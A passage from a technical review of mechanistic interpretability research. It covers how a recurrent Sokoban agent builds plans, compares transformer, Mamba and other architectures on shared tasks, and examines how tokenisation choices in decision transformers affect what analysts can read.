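The two highest scores are weak evidence about planning, because those channels hold the decision just before the output. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, but the test also included moves that push one, which lowered their score. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had mixed the real plan with channels that only correlate with it. Their evidence is strong for the agent's moves but weak for the boxes, where the difference between 86.3% and 82.5% is within the margin of error.

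### How the network builds a route

Once the researchers knew what the channels meant, they could read the weights between them. Each ConvLSTM layer computes several gates, and one of them is

o = tanh(Wₑ∗e + W₁∗h₁ + W₂∗h₂ + b),

where ∗ is convolution, e is the encoded observation, h₁ is the output of the layer below and h₂ is the layer's own previous output. Inside the tanh is an ordinary sum, so the researchers could calculate how much each channel contributed to a gate at each square. This resembles direct logit attribution in a transformer, but it covers only one layer at one tick.

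The LSTM's running sum, the memory vector that Elhage and colleagues see as a forerunner of the residual stream, mattered much less than the layers' outputs. Replacing the vector with its average at the start of each move lowered the solve rate by 21%, and doing the same to the gate that controls forgetting lowered it by less than 3%. Replacing the layers' outputs in this way left the network unable to solve any level. The plan is passed on mainly through the convolutions that read those outputs, so the additive memory contributed little to the success of the explanation.

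The network starts building routes at the objects on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues merged the encoder with the gates to obtain filters that each cover a 9-by-9 patch of the observation. Some of these filters start short pieces of route leading away from boxes and the agent, and others start pieces leading towards targets.

Other 3-by-3 filters, the "plan-extension kernels", then lengthen these pieces. Let R(x, y) be the activity of "box right" at column x and row y, with rows counted from the top, and let D(x, y) be the same for "box down". Without the gates and the upward moves, the input to "box right" is roughly

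w·R(x − 1, y) + w·R(x + 1, y) + v·D(x, y − 1) + v·D(x + 1, y).

The first term extends a route forwards. If the plan includes pushing a box right from the square on the left, the box will arrive at this square and can keep going. The second term extends a route backwards, since pushing the box right from this square would bring it to one where the plan already includes pushing it right. The other two terms do the same for routes with a turn. Because w is larger than v, continuing straight counts for more than turning. These filters encode where each push takes a box, so the network has part of a model of the game even though nobody trained it to predict the next position.

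Filters that respond to walls and targets, along with some of the object channels, stop the route by adding negative values at squares where it should not continue. The extension kernels spread negative values along a route just as they spread positive ones, so negative values at a dead end can erase the steps that led to it.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this on a 20-by-20 level. A route grew backwards from the target, went straight on at a junction, turned and hit a wall. Negative values from the wall travelled back along the route and weakened it until the other branch at the junction took over. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. The same change, made in many similar situations across 512 levels, kept the neighbouring part of the route from disappearing in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only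 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers think the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also have other uses.

One of these uses is to choose between routes. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, so the strongest suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, one started slightly stronger and eliminated the other within about two steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes remained. The network learned this winner-takes-all arrangement within the first 1% of its two billion training steps.

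Finally, the network turns the chosen route into a move. The agent must stand above a box to push it down, so one "agent down" channel copies a "box down" channel one square higher. Other channels pick out the move planned at the agent's square and spread it across the board, where the policy head reads it.

This account also suggests an answer to the earlier disagreement about search. The network does compare alternative routes, but it uses the strength of their activity instead of a separate score. If the network takes whichever route connects strongly first, a route's length should not matter in itself. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues loaded two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one.

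### Repairing the network on larger boards

Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account to fix a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, activity along a route fades after 10 to 15 squares, so the route never reaches the box. If the extension kernels are too weak for such distances, strengthening them should help. The researchers applied a constant multiplier to the weights that carry the layers' outputs forward, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level it had failed before.

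The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 solved the level, while at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop on a board of the same size. The smaller number is probably right. At 1.2, the network could also solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15 before.

The repair is good evidence that fading routes caused the failure. It is weaker evidence for the role of the extension kernels in particular, because the researchers scaled many other weights at the same time. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well. The researchers also had to replace the network's hidden layer, which accepts only one board size. They used a small linear readout from the 2024 study that agreed with the original layer's choice of action about 78% of the time.

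### How complete is the explanation?

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as the most detailed of any network this complex. The network has 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than a language model, but they argue that explanations of language models usually concern simpler algorithms or hold only for particular prompts, while fuller explanations concern much smaller networks. They also say that studies of look-ahead in chess networks cover particular mechanisms, not the whole algorithm. Bloom's one-layer decision transformer belongs with the small networks in this comparison. Its obstacle-avoidance circuit was also explained from the weights, but the behaviour is much simpler.

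The claim is reasonable, although it depends on how one weighs the size of a network against the detail of the explanation. The paper describes the network as only partly reverse-engineered. The researchers can't explain when the agent interrupts its work on one box to move another. Sometimes the network changes its plan because of a seemingly irrelevant detail, such as a slightly different obstacle. The researchers suggest that the critic counts the active squares in the path channels, but they did not test this, so the value head remains largely unexplained.

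The extension kernels also show clearer patterns when the researchers average over many filters than they do individually. Many individual filters from "box down" to "box down" match the ideal pattern, but most do not. Some of these are merely shifted or have an extra square or two, which would not change the explanation much. The rest could contain details that are lost in the averages, perhaps including the causes of the unexplained changes of plan.

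The main findings do not depend on a single training run. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks, labeled their channels with an automatic method, and found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, including both long-term and short-term ones. All four networks had similar extension kernels on average, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. They did not report repeating their interventions on these networks. On the original network, the automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones, with an F1 score of 0.74 for the box and agent channels.

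### Did recurrence help?

Recurrence probably made this network easier to explain, although it could also have made it harder, because every output feeds back into later computations. The network uses the same filters at every tick and every move, so an analyst who understands one extension kernel has explained many steps of planning. The shared filters also let the researchers lengthen the network's routes by scaling a single set of weights. In a network without recurrence, each layer could extend routes with different filters, and an analyst would have to examine them all.

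Bush and colleagues tested some related designs. One had nine ConvLSTM layers and only one tick per move, so it could not reuse its filters within a move. Its plan for the boxes was clearly readable only in layers 6 to 8, and its plan for the agent only in the last two layers, whereas every layer of the original network held a readable plan. Editing the nine-layer network's box plan worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probes were more accurate in layer 8.

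They also trained a 24-block ResNet without recurrence, and single-square probes could read its plans too. The box predictions improved until about the tenth block and the agent predictions until about the sixteenth, which suggests that the network plans the pushes first and then its own steps. Adding the probes' vectors could steer the agent, most reliably in the first block. A network can therefore have a readable plan without recurrence, but recurrence seems to have made it easier for the researchers to take the next step of explaining from the weights how the plan grows.

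### Networks without a map

All of these networks keep one set of values for each square of the board from the first layer to the last, so an analyst can overlay a channel on the board and see the route. Even the ResNet has no pooling layers, unlike the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied. This layout suits Sokoban because each push affects only neighbouring squares. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed receives each square as a single pixel whose colour identifies the object on it, so it has little to learn about recognising objects.

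Bush and colleagues acknowledge that the match between the network's grid-shaped memory and the game's grid probably matters. They expect single-square probes to fail on agents without a spatial layout, such as those that control simulated robots from a list of joint positions. Their results were weaker even in another grid game, a small version of Pac-Man, where they found little sign that a DRC(3,3) stored the direction of each future step. Single-square probes could still predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. A grid-shaped memory makes a plan easier to see, but researchers must still guess which concepts to probe for. Bush and colleagues may have missed the ones this agent plans with, because it seemed to plan towards changing targets, such as a power pill or a ghost it could eat.

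An ordinary LSTM, which stores its memory in one vector, would be a useful comparison. Its gates act on each unit separately, so single units could still be meaningful, but their positions would not correspond to squares on the board. Guez and colleagues trained a version of their network with ordinary LSTM layers, keeping the three layers and three ticks, and it solved only 74% of the test levels. If its plans proved harder to read, weaker planning could be part of the reason, along with the lack of a map.

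Probes can still read simple facts from recurrent agents without a spatial layout. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) examines agents that use a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Each agent sees its own state only at the first step, then exchanges messages with a partner. Linear probes recovered the agent's own state perfectly at all ten steps. Their accuracy on the partner's state started at chance and was almost perfect after two rounds of messages. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses similar probes to test whether GRU agents trained with PPO keep track of a task's hidden state. Like the early Sokoban probes, these methods show what the memory contains but do not explain from the weights how the network updates it.

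A theory of what such a memory should contain could help analysts decide where to look. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) proposes that a recurrent agent need not store everything it believes about its surroundings, only the part that determines the best action. The theory covers linear recurrent networks and related models, but not LSTMs or GRUs, because their gates break its assumptions. Analysts studying LSTMs and GRUs have no map to match against the memory, and they can't use this theory to predict what its units should represent.

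## What happens when the task stays the same and the architecture changes?

The agents researchers have explained so far differ in task, input and size as well as architecture. A fair test would be to train a transformer and a convolutional or recurrent network on the same task and data, then put equal effort into explaining each. Nobody seems to have done this for agents. The closest evidence comes from maze-solving transformers, whose task is almost the same as the convolutional maze network's, and from language models, where researchers can change the architecture without changing the training data.

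### Transformers that write out maze paths

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* examines two six-layer transformers that receive a maze as text. The text lists every pair of connected squares in random order, with a semicolon after each pair, then names the start and the target. Each square has its own token. The models continue the text with the squares along the shortest path. One model, Stan, solves 96.6% of mazes, and the other, Terry, solves 94.3%.

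In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to the two squares just before it. The heads copy both squares into the semicolon's vector, so a single token represents the connection between them. Stan's three heads divide the squares by colour, as on a chessboard, with one mostly handling one colour and two mostly handling the other.

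The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after the first layer, then used decision trees to find the features that predict whether a connection is present. Terry has one feature for each connection. Stan uses two, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections. For Stan, the directions that the heads write closely match the autoencoder's features, so the two lines of evidence agree well.

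Switching on the feature for a missing connection can make a model plan a path through the wall. This worked for Stan in 35% of cases. Switching features off was generally less effective and never worked for Stan, but Stan's result is weak evidence because the test mazes contained more connections than Stan could handle. Stan could sometimes use an extra connection that the researchers added internally, even though it failed when the same connection was in the text.

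This explanation is deeper than the one for the cheese-tracking channels in the maze network because it includes how attention heads build the representation. But it covers only the first layer, so it doesn't explain how the other five find a path. Researchers studying the convolutional network similarly knew where it represents the cheese but not how it combines that location with information about the walls.

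The transformers were not clearly easier to steer, either. In an earlier study of maze-solving transformers, linear probes could not isolate any features that changed behaviour. The later paper suggests that in a model like Stan, editing along a probe's direction also disturbs the general semicolon feature. But Mini and colleagues found channels in the convolutional network by eye and redirected the agent by changing one number.

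The two maze projects are too different to settle the question, as the table shows.

| | Maze-solving transformers | Convolutional maze network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, with one token per square | Pixels |
| Walls | Implied by a list of open connections | Drawn in the image |
| Target | Named in the text | Cheese in the image, always near the top right in training |
| Output | The whole path | One move at a time |
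| Training | Predicting shortest paths | PPO on the agent's own play |
| Value output | None | Yes |
| Training mazes | Up to 6 by 6 | Often larger |
| Size | 6 layers, about 19 million parameters | 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million parameters |
| Analysis software | TransformerLens | The team's own tools |
| What researchers explained | Which squares connect | Where the cheese is |

The transformers also never receive a new observation after a move, so they are not quite agents. Because the target is always in the text, training does not push them to develop the maze network's competing tendency to head for the corner.

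Stan and Terry are a better controlled pair. They were trained on the same task and data and are almost the same size, but they differ in their number of heads and in how they encode each token's position. Stan's heads are easier to read, while Terry's features are cleaner, so even a modest change within one architecture can affect which part of a network is easiest to explain. With only one model of each kind, though, some of the difference may be due to chance.

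### Recurrent language models with a residual stream

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models that perform about as well as transformers of similar size. They replace attention with a memory of fixed size, which they update at each token. A Mamba layer first applies a short convolution that mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, write the next step as

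hₜ = Aₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ + D xₜ,

where x is one coordinate of the convolution's output after a non-linear function, h is the memory for that coordinate and y is the result. A, B and C depend on the current input. The layer multiplies y by a gate, applies a linear map and adds the outcome to a residual stream.

An analyst who holds A, B and C fixed at their values from a run can expand the memory into a sum over tokens:

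yₜ = D xₜ + Σⱼ Cₜ (Aₜ ⊙ … ⊙ Aⱼ₊₁ ⊙ Bⱼ) xⱼ,

with j running from the first token to the current one. An attention head with frozen attention weights produces the same kind of sum. Mamba therefore keeps the transformer's residual stream and has a rough equivalent of attention.

This limits what we can learn about agents from Mamba. Comparing it with a transformer tests the effect of replacing attention, but not the effect of removing the residual stream, whose absence was Turner's complaint about the maze network.

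### Steering, lenses and probes

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three interpretability methods developed for transformers on recurrent models. One was steering, in which they averaged the difference in the residual stream between answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, then added this vector while the model ran. Their best-matched pair was Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same text collection. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer. It had little or no effect on several behaviours in either model.

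Applying a steering vector directly to the recurrent memory also worked in both Mamba and RWKV, although combining it with ordinary steering added only a little. An analyst can't do quite the same in a transformer, which has no single compressed memory to edit.

The tuned lens is a way to read a model's developing prediction from a middle layer. If r is the residual stream at that layer, the method learns a matrix M and a vector b for which

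LayerNorm(M r + b) × unembedding

comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these readings became more accurate from layer to layer. The method relies on layers that normalise their input and add their output to a running sum, and all these models have such layers.

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and the transformer BTLM to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions with the name "Alice" and tested whether the probes could still find the correct answer in hard "Bob" questions. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Logistic regression scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. Another method has reported scores of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.52 on the transformer, but the 0.52 is probably a misprint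 because the transformer's scores on the individual tasks average 0.71. A related test for unusual activations worked slightly better on the transformer, scoring 0.84 against 0.79 on Mamba.

These results are good evidence that the tools still run. They don't show whether researchers could explain both models equally well, because all three methods read or change representations without identifying the computation that produces them. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test circuit-finding methods.

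### A partial circuit in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did test such methods on a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. In their task, one sentence introduces three people, and a second says that two of them gave something to the third. The model has to complete the second sentence with the missing name, which it does correctly about 96% of the time.

Patching suggested that layer 39 was a bottleneck. The researchers then blocked all layers from passing task-relevant information between tokens and restored one layer at a time until the model could do the task again. Layer 39 was always the first layer they had to restore. Its convolution moves information about each name one token forward before the name enters the memory.

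To test how the layer represents names, the researchers averaged its activations for each name. Subtracting the current name's average and adding another name's changed the output as intended more than 95% of the time. An automatic search also found a smaller circuit with 88% accuracy. The search relied on the residual stream, which let them replace one layer's contribution to another layer's input and leave the rest in place.

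They call the result a partial reverse-engineering. They could not say what information earlier layers exchange, how later layers decode the answer or why the names move forward by a token. Researchers had already found a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs a similar task in the transformer GPT-2, and had worked out the heads' roles. That account is more complete, but it does not establish that Mamba is harder to explain, because the models had different sizes and training data and the GPT-2 task used two names instead of three.

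### One task, several architectures

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) made the best controlled comparison in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models from scratch on the same data, changing mainly the component that moves information between tokens. Each model read key-value pairs, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", followed by one of the keys, and had to produce that key's value.

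Transformers normally solve this task in two steps. One layer stores each key at the token of its value, and an induction head in a later layer finds it there. To test whether other models do the same, Arora and colleagues changed the key in the input, which made the models answer incorrectly, then restored the original activations at one token just before the second layer. The table gives the average probability of the right answer for the largest models.

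| Architecture | Original input | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based (convolution and linear attention) | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet (another recurrent design) | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

Attention and Based store the key at the value, as expected. Mamba and DeltaNet have already computed the answer by the end of the first layer. When Arora and colleagues patched the convolution inside that layer, they found that nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task associate keys with values. These models store the association at the next key, one token later than a transformer does, and the memory then retrieves it within the same layer. Because both steps happen in one layer, an analyst might wrongly conclude that Mamba does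 not use the two-step method.

Patching worked equally well on every architecture, but understanding Mamba took a second experiment inside the layer. A tool can therefore run properly and still mislead someone who expects the network to be arranged like a transformer. The extra work was modest and the tasks were artificial, so these results are stronger evidence of a difference in effort than of a limit on what researchers can explain.

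The mechanism also depends on the task, so a network's architecture is not always enough to predict how it will solve a problem. In a harder version of the task, where keys and values are not always next to each other, Mamba models without the convolution learned the same two-layer method as a transformer.

### Shared features

Different architectures might still represent similar things. Wang, Ge and colleagues (*Towards Universality*, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data. For each transformer feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens.

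The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two transformers that differed only in their random seed and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same transformer. So changing the architecture made little difference beyond what retraining would cause. Comparing single neurons instead of autoencoder features showed almost no similarity.

The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Complex features matched less well, although an analyst would need them most when explaining a difficult decision. Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba continues a repeated sequence and found the same one-token shift reported in the other two studies. The shift now appears in Mamba models of several sizes and on different tasks, but its purpose is still unclear.

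A later result sounds stronger than it is. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in a small Pythia model. They measured the overlap between two features as

number of tokens where both are active / number of tokens where at least one is active.

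They counted anything above 0.35 as aligned, after seeing that the best matches ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. Even the best-matched pair, at 0.41, was active together on less than half of the tokens where either feature was active. They didn't compare these matches with random features, so we can't tell how much overlap would occur by chance.

The choice of method can also bias the comparison towards similarity. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns one set of features for two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders tend to learn shared features at the expense of those found in only one model, and develops a version that isolates the model-specific features better. Even if two models share features, only part of an analyst's work would transfer, because Arora and colleagues' results show that networks can reach the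 same answer while moving the information through different places.

### Comparing a student with its teacher

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, Bloom proposes comparing the action preferences of MemoryDT with those of its convolutional and recurrent teacher. This would be a more direct test for agents, since both can play the same game from the same kind of observation. No one appears to have published this comparison, or a circuit-by-circuit comparison of any game-playing transformer with the agent it imitates.

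Comparing MemoryDT's preferences with the teacher's would not be enough to show what caused any difference. Bloom made the teacher choose actions much more randomly than usual in two thirds of the recorded episodes, so MemoryDT could copy those records perfectly and still prefer different actions than the teacher normally does. A better test would train a second convolutional and recurrent network on the same records, then apply the same interventions to that network and MemoryDT.

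An explanation of the student may also not apply to the teacher. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a transformer with half as many layers that was trained to match GPT-2's outputs. On a task of continuing number sequences, the student relied more heavily on fewer components and had no equivalent of one of the teacher's early attention heads. They found similar reorganisation in two other pairs of models. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes training the student to match the teacher's internal components as well, because a student trained only on outputs has to develop its own way of doing the task.

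Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, come closest to Bloom's proposal, although their teacher is the transformer and their student is recurrent. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llamba-8B, a Mamba-type model trained to imitate it. To answer multiple-choice questions, both models use "gather" heads to collect each answer option into one token, then "aggregate" heads to retrieve the right option.

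The mechanism is more concentrated in the transformer. In cut-down versions of the models, Llama kept 98% of its score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba-7B, which did not learn from Llama, needed four to keep 86%. Llama and Llamba both have these heads in layers 16 and 17, which is less surprising because the training method also aligned individual layers.

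Bick and colleagues tested the difference by building another student, training each recurrent layer separately to copy the corresponding layer of Llama. It scored 33% on the exam, compared with 67% for Llama. Putting back Llama's layer 17 raised the score to 50%, and putting back one attention head raised it to 44%. For most other layers, putting back Llama's version did not help.

Attention seems to make this mechanism easier to find. When several weaker components share a job, removing one has less effect, and the analyst has more pieces to identify. Attention could also help the analyst with agents that need to recall something from earlier in an episode, but it would not help much with an agent that chooses its move from a single complete image.

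### Software and accumulated practice

Part of the transformer's advantage comes from the work people have already put into it. Bloom and the maze-transformer researchers could build on TransformerLens, while Mini and colleagues had to write their own tools. Bloom also built an app that shows MemoryDT's preferences over actions while the user controls the agent, which made it easy to test unusual situations.

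Researchers can transfer much of this software to other architectures. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used MambaLens, a library that provides similar access to Mamba. Arora and colleagues trained their Mamba models with code optimised for speed, so they had to load them into a plain version of the code before they could intervene inside a layer. They checked that the models still performed the same. Nagaraj and colleagues could download a sparse autoencoder for Pythia but had to train one for Mamba. These steps take extra work, but later analysts can avoid most of it by reusing what has already been built.

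Analysts also learn from experience what to look for. All three circuit studies of Mamba used tasks that researchers had already studied in transformers. This saved time, but the studies started with questions and tests suited to transformers. Steering Mamba's memory is one of the few methods designed around something transformers lack.

Barez and colleagues say in their survey that researchers have adapted several methods to Mamba and RWKV "with varying success". They also point out that circuit research began with convolutional image classifiers. Convolutions process nearby pixels together, which might even make their circuits more modular than those in transformers, but there are still few large studies of modern convolutional networks. The shortage of detailed explanations is therefore weak evidence that these networks are harder to explain.

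Existing tools do not automatically suit every transformer, either. Many recent language models replace each MLP with a set of smaller "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues warn that patching an activation in such a model can change which experts the later layers select. The analyst then has to separate the effect of the patched information from the effect of sending the token through different experts.

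## How much depends on how observations are turned into tokens?

An attention head can only assign weights to tokens, so how the designer divides the input into tokens limits what an attention pattern can show. The designer also chooses the numbers that represent each object, and these can change what the agent learns. Both choices come before the network's first layer and may explain part of the difference between Bloom's agents and the convolutional ones.

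### When an obstacle looks like three quarters of a goal

MiniGrid describes each square with three numbers: codes for the object, its colour and its state, such as whether a door is open. Bloom fed these numbers straight into the first agent's linear layer. The codes are only labels, but a linear layer treats them as quantities. An obstacle has object code 6 and the goal has 8, so an obstacle's code shifts the agent's preferences in the same direction as the goal's code, and three quarters as much.

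For the square directly ahead, the trained network weights the object code by 0.27 and the colour code by −0.742, and these weights show how the two codes combine to make "forward" more likely.

| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Push from object | Push from colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty floor | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.54 | −3.71 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 1.62 | −1.48 | 0.14 |
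| Goal | 8 | 1 | 2.16 | −0.74 | 1.42 |

The shared object weight may explain why early versions of the agent avoided the goal as well as obstacles. If training lowers that weight to keep the agent away from obstacles, the push towards an obstacle falls by six times the change in the weight, and the push towards the goal falls by eight times the change.

Bloom fixed this by over-sampling the last step of each recorded episode during training. In a successful episode, that step is the move onto the goal, the one decision where a high object code should mean going forward. With more training on this step, the network could presumably learn to use the colour codes to tell the goal from an obstacle. Bloom thought the fix would be unnecessary with one-hot coding, which replaces each code with a row of zeros and a single 1, so that the network has a separate weight for every kind of object.

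Bloom also blames the codes for the fact that the embedding pushes the agent away from walls much more strongly than from obstacles. But the codes didn't prevent the embedding from pushing the agent away from obstacles too. With an object weight of 0.27, any colour weight between −0.81 and −2.16 would have pushed the agent away from obstacles and towards the goal, and the actual weight of −0.742 is just outside this range. The requested return may be a better explanation. The embedding of the observation can't depend on the requested return, and the agent avoids walls whatever return is requested but avoids obstacles only at some requested returns. Bloom's later results with a cleaner encoding were a little easier to interpret.

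### A separate vector for every fact

MemoryDT, Bloom's second agent, uses one-hot coding. Each of the 49 squares in view has 20 yes-or-no entries for the possible objects, colours and states, which makes 980 entries in all. The network learns a vector for each entry and adds up the vectors for everything present:

token = Σ I(x, y, c) · v(x, y, c),

where I is 1 if the square at column x and row y has property c, and 0 if it doesn't.

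This makes observations easy to edit. An analyst can put a ball on a square by adding one vector, and knows exactly how the token changes. Bloom and Bailey made their decoys this way. They added only the vector for the object, without one for its colour, so each decoy was a colourless key or ball that the game could not produce.

The encoding also makes features easier to read. An analyst can take the dot product of any direction with each item's vector and arrange the results on the grid. Bloom and Bailey call this a feature map and compare it to the heat maps of convolutional layers, where each channel provides a similar picture directly.

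The vectors reflect which objects can appear together in the game. A key and a ball can't occupy the same square, and their vectors for that square tended to point in opposite directions. A key at (1,2) and a ball at (5,2) appear together in one arrangement of the targets, and their vectors pointed in similar directions. Vectors for important items also tended to grow longer during training, but length is an imperfect guide to importance. One of the longest vectors was for a ball at (0,6), where a ball should appear only if the agent moves it.

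This encoding loses spatial structure. Bloom notes in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* that the network receives each object or colour at each position as an independent feature. MemoryDT could learn the task just as well if the 49 squares were shuffled the same way in every observation, but a convolutional network would do worse because its filters rely on which squares are adjacent. A convolutional network also uses the same filters at every position, whereas MemoryDT has to learn separately that a key at (2,6) and a key at (4,2) can mean the same thing.

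Symbolic input also removes the need for visual processing, so an explanation of MemoryDT has less to cover than one of the maze network, even if both account for the same share of each agent's behaviour.

### One token, one attention weight

A decision transformer normally encodes each observation as a single token. An attention head gives that token a single weight, so the attention pattern can show which past observation a head used but not which object in it mattered.

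*Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a transformer that estimates the return of each action and receives one token per observation. In a memory task on a 7-by-7 grid, later tokens attended strongly to an observation that contained a green beacon. The beacon is the likely reason, since the agent needs to remember it, but the same token also included the walls and the agent's position. An analyst would have to edit the beacon out of the observation to confirm that it caused the attention.

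In the first layer, an analyst can partly get around this by using the weights. If an observation token x is the sum of item vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, then

W_O W_V x = W_O W_V v₁ + W_O W_V v₂ + …

This gives the amount each item adds to a head's output, as long as the analyst holds any LayerNorm scale fixed. Bloom used the same idea to draw the effects of head 1 in the one-layer agent as a grid of squares. In a deeper network, this method stops working after the first MLP, which combines the items nonlinearly.

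### Smaller tokens

A designer can also divide the input more finely, or less.

| What one token holds | What an attention weight can single out | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| A whole time step | A moment in the past | The return, observation and action |
| A whole observation | One past observation | Everything in view |
| An image patch | A region of one image | Everything in that region |
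| A square of the board | One square | The square's contents |
| An object | One object | Its properties, such as colour and position |
| One component of a state or action | One sensor reading or one button | Nothing |

*Unified token representations for sequential decision models* (2025) takes the coarsest option, fusing the return, state and action into one token to save computation. An analyst could then no longer patch the requested return by replacing a token. *PASTA* (2023) uses much finer tokens, one for each component of a robot's state and action. This improved performance on later tasks across different robots, but the comparison did not measure interpretability.

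The maze-solving transformers and the chess network Leela use one token per square, so an analyst can see which squares an attention head connects. Image patches are less convenient because an object can span several patches and a patch can contain several objects.

Smaller tokens also give researchers more to examine. Nine views of a 7-by-7 grid take up nine tokens in MemoryDT but would take up 441 with one token per square. Each head would have about 2,400 times as many pairs of observation tokens to compare. The network would also have to do work that MemoryDT's embedding does by addition. The maze-solving transformers, for example, use several first-layer heads to join connected squares. Researchers could see this step clearly, but they also had to explain it.

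Information also doesn't stay in the token where it started. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) tested language models on a map with 25 cells, each of which was free, blocked or not yet revealed. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-32B's vector at the last prompt token identified 97.9% of the cells correctly and recovered the entire map in 79% of cases. Guessing the most common label for each position got about 61% of cells right and never recovered the entire map. Once a model has gathered the map into one token, attention to that token is as ambiguous as attention to one of MemoryDT's observations. The probe can still read the cells, but as the paper's title suggests, this doesn't mean the model uses them.

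### Splitting an action into its parts

*Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (Moodley, Thambi and colleagues, 2024) split actions into finer tokens in ViZDoom, a first-person shooting game in which the agent makes several choices at once. In the Deadly Corridor level, the agent chooses whether to turn, walk, step sideways and attack. An ordinary decision transformer puts all four choices into one token. Moodley and colleagues gave each choice its own token, which raised the number of tokens per time step from three to six.

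The full method also mixes the current image into every action token. For each action, it joins a one-hot code for the action to the embedding of the image, then passes both through a small network. On My Way Home, a level where the agent has to find its way through connected rooms, the full method scored 0.964 out of 1. A version with separate action tokens, without the image mixed in, scored 0.747. But with a context twice as long, the version without the image scored 0.960, the full method 0.928 and an ordinary decision transformer 0.243.

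Moodley and colleagues say that the new tokens make the agent more interpretable, but their evidence is attention plots. In one example from Deadly Corridor, the agent fires at an enemy at step 21, and the "attack" tokens at steps 31 and 32 attend to that step. They conclude that the earlier state influences the later attacks, but this doesn't follow, because the network predicts its actions from the state token. The attack token for step 31 enters the sequence only after the network has chosen that attack, so its attention can affect only later decisions.

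When the image is mixed in, a head that attends to an "attack" token may be using either the action or the picture of the enemy. The version without the image would be easier to interpret, and given a long enough context, it performed just as well on My Way Home. Researchers could test what the heads use by replacing individual action tokens, but Moodley and colleagues did not report such a test.

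### Nine copies of the same request

MemoryDT's context contains the requested return nine times, once for each time step, and an analyst has to change all nine tokens together. This is because the difference between two successive returns-to-go is the reward the agent received in between:

R̂ₜ − R̂ₜ₊₁ = rₜ.

If the analyst changed only the latest token from 0.9 to 0, the sequence would describe an agent that had just earned 0.9 and kept playing, which never happens in this task because a reward ends the episode. For tasks with frequent rewards, *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) uses a similar edit, adding the same number to every return token in the context, which keeps the differences between tokens, and so the past rewards, the same.

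Changing all the return tokens together keeps the input realistic but doesn't show which copies the network uses. When Bloom lowered the requested return from 0.90 to 0, the attention pattern of one first-layer head in MemoryDT changed sharply, and later return and action tokens began to attend to the return token at one time step. Bloom did not explain why. An analyst could investigate by blocking attention to one return token at a time, much as Fang and Rajan did with recorded transitions.

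A designer could also avoid the problem. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* shows that the earlier return tokens add only information about past rewards. In a standard task, an agent can choose well without that information if it has its past observations and actions. Blocking attention to every return token except the latest changed the average score by at most 1.5 points on any of nine robot-locomotion datasets. A designer should therefore be able to train a decision transformer with one readable request and lose little performance.

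The paper's own design goes further and removes the return from the sequence. If x is the final vector after normalisation, the network computes

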